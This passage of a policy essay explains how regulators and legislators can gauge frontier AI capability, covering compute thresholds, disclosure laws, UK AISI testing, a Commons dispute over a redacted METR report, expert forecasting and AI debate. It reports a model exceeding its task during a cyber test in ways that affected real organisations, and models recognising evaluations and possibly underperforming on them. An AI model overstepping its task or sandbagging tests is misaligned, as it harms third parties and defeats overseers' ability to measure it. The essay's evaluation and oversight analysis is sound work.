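where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵, so this one would just qualify. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its line at 10²⁶ and includes later fine-tuning in the count. The same model would need about eight times as much training to reach it.

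A regulator can check the operation count without seeing the model. If a developer ran 20,000 chips for 90 days and each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total would be 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, over the European threshold and under the Californian one. The developer also knows the approximate total before training starts, when there is no model to test.

Training compute becomes a weaker proxy for capability as training becomes more efficient. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an efficiency gain as a fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If that amount halves every year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations to train could be matched three years later by one that needed an eighth as many, which would be well below the threshold.

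Lawmakers could lower the threshold each year, but they would need to know by how much. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which a newer model design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. No single annual correction would fit both sizes of run. A lower threshold would also cover more developers whose models are far from the frontier.

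Neither law counts the computation a model uses when it runs. If a system solves a problem in 20% of its attempts and can recognise a correct solution, giving it 20 attempts raises its chance of success to almost 99% without changing its training computation. A single threshold also suits some fields badly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an order by President Biden, since revoked, that set a general threshold of 10²⁶ operations but one a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on genetic sequences.

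The EU allows for some of these errors. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model doesn't belong in the designated category. Used this way, a threshold is a reasonable way to decide which developers have to answer questions about capability, but it doesn't measure capability itself.

### What the law makes developers reveal

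| Rule | Which models | What developers reveal about capability | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | How they tested the model, the results, and the computing power used in training | The Commission, on request |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties for companies earning over $500 million a year | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, for new releases and for models in internal use | The public for releases, a state emergency office for internal use |
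| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier models from large developers | How they assess catastrophic risk, and any safety incident within 72 hours | The public for the methods, state officials for incidents |
| US framework of June 2026 | The most capable models, if the developer agrees | The model itself, up to 30 days before release | The federal government |

The EU has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for its own tests and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

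SB 53 is more useful for learning about models that never go on sale, because large developers have to send California a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. But the reported risk can stay low while capability rises. If a model becomes twice as good at finding software flaws and its developer adds better safeguards, the developer can truthfully report that the risk is still low. None of these rules requires a score on a common scale, so an official with summaries from five companies would struggle to say which had the most capable system.

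The American framework is officially voluntary, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Federal officials may learn a lot from early access, but very little of it reaches the public. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported growing concern in September about how little the administration had disclosed about the framework.

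### What the UK's testers can see

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is the best-known government tester. It has technical skill but no legal right to access models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory access among ten gaps in British AI safety policy and notes that AISI is not a regulator. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) disclaimed any wish to impose requirements on developers.

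This arrangement failed at least once in 2026. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had released the model without British testing, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Ruberry described fears in the UK that Washington would end up doing all such reviews. Access evidently resumed, because the institute later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. A regulator tracking Anthropic's progress through these tests would still lack a result for Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic chose not to submit it.

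In *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a written parliamentary exchange, a minister said on 3 December that AISI was still testing the most capable models before deployment. The MP's question mentioned Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. A right to test models before release would be of little use in that case, so access rules for tracking capability gains should apply from a model's first internal use.

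Testing can also do harm. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had switched on internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

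The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) lists tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a reassessment of how the institute designs its tests. The testers had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. Safer tests may therefore show less of what a model can do, and a lower score after the pause could reflect the new rules instead of a weaker model.

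Secure testing is expensive. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced another £500 million in November for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but did not specify how much would go to testing.

### When the system suspects a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected a test in 85% of runs.

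A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't distort the results if the model behaves the same way regardless. Anthropic therefore uses a stricter measure, which looks inside the model for signs that the suspicion influenced a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts showed such signs, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The post fairly criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of which way the model's behaviour changed, or by how much, since readers need both to correct a test result for the effect.

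These figures come mostly from tests of behaviour, but a model that recognises a capability test may also perform below its ability, which makes a low score weaker evidence that the ability is missing. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a system can carry out a certain cyberattack. If her test would reveal the ability 90% of the time when it is present, and the system fails, that chance falls to 9%. If the test would reveal it only half the time, because the system may hold back or the testers may have set it up badly, the chance falls only to 33%. The regulator in the earlier example, who should act at any probability above 10%, would act only in the second case.

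A verified success doesn't have this weakness. Authorities can also ask developers for records of ordinary use, where a model is less likely to behave as if it were being tested. If the records show the model doing something it failed to do in testing, its test score was too low.

### Figures a regulator could collect every quarter

Tests of finished models reveal little about how much AI is speeding up the research behind the next ones. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Five come from experiments, such as comparisons of AI systems, people and mixed teams on the same research tasks. Two come from staff surveys, three from records of daily work and four from company-level records. Chan and colleagues recommend interpreting several metrics together because no single one tracks automation perfectly.

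They suggest four measures for confidential reporting to governments: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, the distribution of computing power, and computing's share of research spending. The first two are hard to collect as routine statistics. Staff may understate how much they relied on AI for a decision, and a company may report few subversion attempts only because it is bad at detecting them. A regulator would do better to require a report whenever a company finds a serious subversion attempt.

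The other two are better suited to a quarterly form, and two more of the 14 could join them:

- **Computing's share of research spending.** The company can take this from its accounts. A rising share may mean that AI is replacing paid researchers, or only that chips have become more expensive.
- **Where the computing power goes.** If more of it goes to running models inside the company, AI is probably doing more of the work. Companies would first need common categories.
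- **Number of researchers by team.** Personnel departments already have this. The number may rise for a while even as automation spreads, because AI can make each researcher more valuable until it can do the whole job.
- **What AI systems may do without human approval.** A growing list shows that the company is handing over more control, whatever its benchmark scores.

Some companies already report similar figures, but in forms that can't be compared. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) describes how far companies now use AI to build AI. According to Faisal, OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Nobody outside the companies has audited either number.

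The definitions matter a great deal. On OpenAI's figure, agents account for two-thirds of the combined cost of agents and researchers. Counting the researchers' stock would lower that to half if the stock is worth as much as the rest of their pay. The figure also depends on whether OpenAI valued the agents' use at its own cost or at the price customers pay. Similarly, AI could "lead" a piece of work by planning it or by doing most of the typing. A regulator that made every developer use the same definition would learn more from four quarterly reports than from these two announcements.

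### The Commons committee and the missing evidence

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which produced *Guardrails for growth*, started by asking four companies and AISI in September to give evidence on 13 October. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed possible questions, including whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing. Questions like this reveal a company's policy, but they won't reveal a measurement that the questioners don't know exists.

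METR's assessment of research acceleration, published on 5 November, listed the kinds of evidence that Anthropic had removed, so the committee could ask for something specific. On 27 November the committee's chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the complete report by 4 December. Anthropic could instead justify each cut, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

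On the day of the deadline, Anthropic refused to give the committee either the report or the omitted material. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. White gave one general reason for all the redactions. California's SB 53 requires slightly more when a developer redacts a document it must publish under the law. The developer has to describe and justify what it cut, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

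Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted the case for keeping commercial secrets out of print but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a committee in private. He wrote that his committee had to judge the risks to the country and that Anthropic itself had called METR's findings serious. He added that the company's reasoning strengthened the concern that AI developers put competition ahead of public safety. Neither side had published a further reply by 5 December.

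Byrne's argument is stronger as it stands. Anthropic's reason supports keeping the evidence from rivals, but not from a committee of eleven MPs. The company could answer that the committee might leak or publish what it received. White does not argue this in the letter, but there is a precedent. In 2018 another Commons committee published about 250 pages of internal Facebook documents that a court in California had sealed. The committee had obtained them from an American businessman visiting London.

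That case also shows the limits of the committee's power. Select committees can formally send for people and papers, but in practice they cannot obtain papers held abroad, and the Commons can do little to punish a refusal. Byrne's second letter was a polite request. A committee of the US Congress could subpoena a company based in California.

Confidential access would protect the secrets that publication would expose, but the public would then have to trust the committee's judgment as well as METR's. MPs may also find the evidence hard to interpret, since researchers at METR and Anthropic did. Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, suggest that developers send details of how they build their models only to government, but share evidence about risks with outside experts and other developers as well. They admit that these categories overlap. METR's evidence fits both,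 because a measurement of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving is a trade secret as well as evidence about risk.

They also say a government recipient needs secure handling, technical competence, the authority to act, and independence. The committee is independent of Anthropic but would need help with the technical work. AISI has the specialists but depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access to its models. AISI's staff could read the full report for the committee, which would then publish answers to questions it had set beforehand, such as whether the hidden evidence pointed to a faster or slower pace than METR's public estimate. AISI would find it easier to give an unwelcome answer if the law guaranteed that access.

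Anthropic has its own reason to want such an arrangement. According to White's letter, Anthropic's chief executive had just proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. No authority could enforce that limit without seeing the kind of evidence that Anthropic was withholding from the committee.

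## Weighing experts and arriving at a probability

Even if Anthropic gave the committee METR's complete report, most of the MPs could not check the analysis. They would have to decide how far to believe METR, and whom to believe if another specialist disagreed. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can do this. Plato had raised the same problem when he asked whether a man could tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman argues that a layperson who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have reasons for thinking that one expert knows more than another. He therefore rejects the philosopher John Hardwig's claim that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind.

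### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman looks for such reasons in five places: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records. All five can help in disputes about AI capability, some much more than others.

Arguments help least when they depend on claims that only a specialist can assess. When Naam argued in November that METR's chart overstated AI's performance on real work, most legislators could not have judged his conversion of index scores into time horizons, but they could see that METR's tasks differ from an employee's vague requests. A layperson can also watch how experts handle objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows the subject better. Goldman calls this evidence delicate, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can seem better informed than he is.

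Credentials show that other experts think someone has mastered a field's methods, but not that the person is right about its future. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck in the 1980s by how much respected analysts disagreed about the course of the cold war. Similarly, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, but disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hinton also said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, a forecast that AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts as a miss.

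Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. ForecastBench, which scores AI and human forecasts of real events, provides a smaller example. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, reports in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that superforecasters lead across the board. The Forecasting Research Institute, the nonprofit that runs the test, found the best AI systems roughly level with them in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Someone who knew nothing else should lean towards the nonprofit. But AI systems improve quickly, so a few months between the two comparisons could also explain the difference.

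A bias that a whole field shares is harder to spot because a second opinion from the same field won't reveal it. When AI progress looks fast, people who sell AI attract more investors and people who study its dangers attract more funding. Both groups may therefore overestimate how fast AI is progressing, even though they usually oppose each other.

Agreement adds little evidence if the experts copied each other. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so the agreement of a thousand followers is no better evidence than the guru's opinion alone.

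### How a layperson can read a track record

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five sources of evidence. The obvious objection is that a layperson can't tell how often an expert has been right about AI without knowing the right answers, and if she could work those out, she wouldn't need an expert.

Goldman replies that a question can be out of a layperson's reach at one time and easy at another. Today only someone with an astronomer's knowledge can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether one happens. If someone keeps getting such questions right in advance, and each had many possible answers, luck is a poor explanation. A layperson can then conclude that this person knows something, without learning how the predictions work.

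Anyone can eventually check the answers to some questions about AI, as with the eclipse. For example, only a specialist could say much in January about which test scores AI systems would reach by December, but the scores are public by then. Other questions may never get a public answer. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, but outsiders may never learn the true share, so nobody can build a track record on such questions. A layperson has to rely instead on the expert's record on related questions, and deciding which questions are related takes some expertise. Goldman's reply therefore only partly answers the objection. He also concedes that a layperson can seldom find the record she wants, although a few experts with proven records can vouch for others.

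### Scoring a forecast

A forecasting record is useful only if somebody scores it fairly. The usual method for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each question, the scorer subtracts the forecast probability from 1 if the event happened or from 0 if it didn't, and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares over all the questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

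Suppose two advisers forecast whether three AI milestones will arrive by the end of the year:

| Milestone | Outcome | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Happened | 80% (0.04) | 95% (0.0025) |
| Second | Happened | 60% (0.16) | 20% (0.64) |
| Third | Did not happen | 10% (0.01) | 5% (0.0025) |
| Brier score | | 0.07 | 0.215 |

B was closer on two of the three questions but has a much worse score, because squaring makes a confident mistake count heavily. Advisers also get their best expected score under this rule by reporting what they believe. An adviser who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so, 0.25 if she exaggerates to 90%, and 0.30 if she claims to be certain.

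A Brier score means little unless you know how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions were about whether the sun would rise. Forecasters should therefore be compared on the same questions.

To build a calibration record, an adviser writes down each probability in advance, with a date and a rule for what counts as a yes. Once the questions are resolved, a scorer groups the forecasts by stated probability and counts how many events in each group happened. If the adviser said 70% on 40 occasions, about 28 of those events should have happened. If only 20 did, she was overconfident, since chance would rarely produce so large a shortfall. Calibration alone isn't enough. If 30% of the milestones on a list are reached, an adviser who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell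 anyone which ones to expect.

### How forecasters of AI progress have done

Crowds of forecasters are often well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions on four platforms, where the forecast probabilities generally matched how often the events happened. But forecasts in some highly consequential areas showed a systematic bias. Several good groups have also erred in the same direction on AI.

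In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-term questions that had settled by mid-2025. Their accuracy differed on AI, where a good general record didn't carry over. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than expected on three benchmarks. The experts had given those results probabilities of about 21%, 25% and 44%, and the superforecasters 9%, 7% and 20%.

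The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Riemann proof met that description in November 2026. The forecast correctly rated such a result as more likely than not, but it implied a much later date. If the chance was the same every year, 60% by 2040 means only about 8% by November 2026. The median also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. Disagreement accounted for roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and individual experts' own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

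The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so more than four-fifths of the rise that the median expert predicted by the end of the year had already happened.

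The panel's forecast for an 80% horizon of 8 hours may have been even further off. The median expert expected it by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. METR's November update found that the best systems could finish tasks about a working week long. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the curve used earlier, with a slope of 0.6, puts the 80% horizon at about 8 hours. The milestone may therefore have arrived at least a year early, though the comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks.

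Specialists who follow AI research most closely were also surprised in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that happening by November at less than 4%. They offered several explanations for the miss but could not settle on one.

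Scorers should not count this miss in full yet. The tournament questions were resolved using published test scores, whereas METR's figure is an estimate with a wide range. METR would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were 1.3, in which case Greenblatt was about right.

Other forecasters have overestimated AI. AI Forecast Ledger collects what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI. By September it had settled five, and only one, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The four misses include Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their loudness are a poor sample, but the contrast with the panels makes sense, because the panels underestimated test scores while the famous predictions overestimated AI's effects on jobs and society. A legislator who hears that "forecasters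 always underestimate AI" should ask whether the forecasts were about test scores or social effects.

### A worked estimate

A reader can use Bayes' rule to combine experts' reports into a probability. The example claim is that one developer's models have improved at least 1.5 times as fast since October 2025 as before. All the inputs are illustrative.

The reader starts at 30%. Because progress can vary for many reasons, she thinks a lasting change of this size is possible but not likely. In odds, 30% is 3 to 7, or 0.43.

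An evaluator then reports that progress has roughly doubled. The reader thinks she was four times as likely to see this report if the claim is true as if it is false, so the report's likelihood ratio is 4. She multiplies her odds by 4 and gets 1.71, a probability of 63%.

A second team agrees. If it worked independently, with its own data, its report has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds to 5.14 and the probability to 84%. If it analysed the same data as the first team, its agreement is much weaker evidence. With a ratio of 1.2, the odds rise only to 2.06 and the probability to 67%.

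The difference can change a decision. Suppose a regulator thinks a false alarm would do three times as much harm as a missed acceleration. By the rule given at the start, she should act if the probability of an acceleration is above 75%. She would therefore act on two independent reports but wait if the second only repeats the first.

People who start from different places will also end in different places:

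| Starting probability | After the first report | With an independent second report | With a second report on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 57% | 35% |
| 30% | 63% | 84% | 67% |
| 50% | 80% | 92% | 83% |

Two legislators can therefore read the same two reports, accept the same ratios, and still disagree by almost 50 percentage points without either making a mistake. They would learn more by comparing their starting probabilities than by arguing about the reports.

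### Why a second expert on the same data counts for less

The ratio of 1.2 follows from a result in Goldman's paper. Once the first expert has said yes, the second expert's agreement is worth

P(second says yes, given that the first did and the claim is true) / P(second says yes, given that the first did and the claim is false)

Suppose the second team would report an acceleration 90% of the time if there is one. If it works independently, it would wrongly report one 30% of the time, and 90/30 gives the ratio of 3. If it uses the first team's data, whatever misled the first team will probably mislead it too, so its chance of wrongly agreeing might be 75%, and the ratio falls to 90/75, or 1.2. A team that always agreed with the first would have a ratio of exactly 1 and add nothing. A second team that shares the first team's data can be just as accurate as the first and still add very little.

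The reaction to METR's November assessment shows how quickly apparent agreement can build up. Within two weeks, Cotra, Lifland and colleagues, Mowshowitz, and Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) had all written that AI was accelerating AI research. All four relied heavily on METR's report. Cotra works at METR, and she thanks Greenblatt, Lifland and one of Lifland's co-authors for comments or discussion. A reader who counted each as a separate report with a ratio of 3 would multiply their odds by 81. Counting ten commentators this way at a ratio of only 1.2 each would multiply the odds by about 6, although the later ones add even less than the first.

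A second expert's agreement can still add evidence. Goldman notes that the second expert may study the first one's reasons, look for flaws the first missed and agree only after finding none. The redactions in METR's report made that hard to do in this case.

The commentators' surprise deserves a little weight, because Lifland and colleagues and Davidson had expected less, as had METR's own team. But they all rely on the same data, so a flaw in it could mislead them all.

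Sharing an employer can have the same effect as sharing data. Anthropic's February survey covered sixteen people who used the same models, heard the same internal discussions and depended on the same company for their jobs. If fifteen of them agree, their agreement may be worth only two or three independent opinions.

Epoch AI provides a more independent check. In April it tested how well different curves predicted data it had held back, and found an acceleration on three of four capability measures. The check is still only partly independent, because METR's main public measure is a version of Epoch's index. Epoch also attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024, so it could have started well before October 2025. The finding therefore only weakly supports the claim in the worked example.

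A report can also be stronger evidence for one claim than for another. Davidson treats METR's assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating by itself. Readers should update their probability for each claim separately.

### Using AI systems as advisers

A legislator who has no specialist to consult might ask an AI system to explain the evidence. Researchers have studied a more careful version, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers and a non-expert decides between them. They hope that a false argument is easier to expose than to defend.

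In an early experiment in 2022, people answering hard questions about a text did no better after reading arguments for two opposing answers. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Human debaters supported their arguments with quotations from a story that the judges could not see. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

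In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, for instance by having them draft several arguments and choosing the most convincing one. This is presumably because the truth is easier to argue for when an opponent can challenge every claim.

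The judges in these experiments lacked information, but a legislator who reads about AI mostly lacks skill. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both situations, using models as judges, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). On every type of task, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for either answer. They also did better with debate than when answering alone if the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

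In a newer experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge publicly disputed claims about COVID-19. Debate between two AI advisers made them about 10% more accurate than a single AI adviser did. Debate helped people with mainstream views most and sceptics only a little.

These results don't justify relying on one fluent chatbot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a human or an AI persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had voted on which policies to argue about and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved opinion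 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later experiment on donations to a children's charity, the AI system's effect was more than three times that of professional canvassers.

The AI apparently won by writing more. It wrote almost 300 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 such claims and did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

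Listeners could hardly tell which claims were true. The number of inaccurate claims a persuader made barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt the persuader had made things up, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Most of the effect wore off, falling from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but a committee may vote within a week.

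Persuasive AI helped judges in the debate experiments because it argued both sides and the judges could rely on its quotations. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants heard one side at a time, with nobody to challenge it. A legislator can recreate the debate arrangement by asking two systems from different developers to argue opposite cases, limiting each to five sourced claims, and having an assistant check all ten. Checking only a sample would be risky, because if a tenth of a system's claims are false, five random checks will find an error only 41% of the time. She should write down her probability before reading either case. If it moves by 20 points afterward, she can ask which claims changed her estimate.

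AI systems can also serve as forecasters, and they have track records. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best forecasting programs by 0.26 points a question, a difference well within chance. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. A team of all 274 programs did far worse than the ten best, which supports Goldman's warning against going by numbers alone. Alexander (2026) cautions in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to find out how well AI does on less ordinary questions, such as what would happen if some other event occurred. Many policy questions have that form. Two systems that learned from much the same text may share mistakes, so their agreement should also count for less.

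### Stating the belief

A usable statement of belief includes a precise claim, a range, a date and a note of what would change the belief. Cotra's forecast of 14 January has most of these. She predicted the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of 2026, giving a median of 24 hours and a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours.

Because the forecast was precise, she could see within weeks that it was probably wrong. In February, with ten months left, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, which it corrected to about 12 in March. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives her new guess of more than 100 hours and explains the mistake. She had relied mainly on the trend since 2019 of two doublings a year. In 2025 alone, horizons had doubled every 3.5 months, which would have pointed to about 54 hours.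 A prediction that AI would become "much better at programming" would have given her nothing to correct. She doubted, however, that METR would have enough long tasks to measure the new figure, and without that measurement the new forecast can't be scored or add to her track record.

Vague claims need to be made precise before anyone assigns them a probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned Anthropic's loose prediction of "powerful AI" into a precise one and gave it about a 6% chance. Wording matters even for professionals. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute revised an earlier report after a critic found an error about a question that asked panelists to predict the panel's own later judgment. The institute's 2026 survey has a question of the same type. The median expert gave an 80% chance that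 most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, which is not quite the same as an 80% chance that it will exist.

With the illustrative numbers from the worked example, and a second report that used the same data, a legislator could write:

> As of 5 December 2026, there is a 67% chance that this developer's models have improved at least 1.5 times as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before, measured on the developer's version of the Epoch index. Other reasonable starting points give probabilities from 35% to 83%.

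She should then add what would change her mind, preferably with numbers. If a team with different data found a speed-up of less than 1.5 and she gave its report a ratio of 1 to 3, her probability would fall to 41%. If the team confirmed the claim and she gave its report a ratio of 3 to 1, her probability would rise to 86%. A correction to the old scores could matter more than either report. The earlier calculation showed that, for Anthropic, an error of 4 points would be enough to bring the measured speed-up below 1.5, and the claim would then probably be false.

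## Helping the public hold an accurate belief

A legislator who has arrived at 67% still has to explain the number to constituents who have never seen a capability chart. It helps to know what those constituents already believe, because someone who doesn't know what AI can do today needs different information from someone who knows but expects progress to stop.

### What Americans think AI can do

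In August 2026 Anthropic asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

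The two groups largely agreed about the present. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, Park's (박, 2026) Korean summary of the report, the survey listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. It asked when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any company would use it that way.

The agreement is a little weaker than it looks. Between 12% and 21% of the members of the public surveyed answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left them out of the percentages. If the same range applies to the Nobel question, only 31% to 34% of all the adults surveyed expected such a discovery by 2030. The adults also came from a volunteer online panel, so the survey missed anyone who doesn't use the internet.

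Anthropic sells AI, so its surveys need an outside comparison. In July YouGov (2026) asked 1,110 adult citizens whether AI was better or worse than humans at three kinds of question. On factual questions, 44% said better and 18% said worse. The split was 33% to 28% on complex reasoning and 25% to 37% on creativity. In a survey of 51,993 people that Anthropic (2026) commissioned in late 2025, 75% rated AI as good as humans or better at research. The two polls may have found much the same opinions, although YouGov's respondents seem less impressed. Anthropic's 75% includes people who thought AI was only as good as humans, and 72% of YouGov's respondents did not call AI worse at complex reasoning, though some of them were unsure.

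Sacher and colleagues think the groups disagree about 2030 because they have had different experiences of AI. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% say it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Many people have little experience with AI. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 36% said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, but 34% did so less often than several times a week. But other explanations are possible. People who expect a lot from AI are more likely to take a job at an AI company, and METR's 2025 trial of programmers showed that daily users can misjudge how much time AI saves them.

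### Which beliefs a survey can mark wrong

People who think that AI cannot write a working computer program are mistaken, and researchers can score that survey answer as wrong. But people who doubt that AI will make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 may turn out to be right. The gap between 39% and 91% is a disagreement about the future, so a campaign that moved the public to 91% might spread an error.

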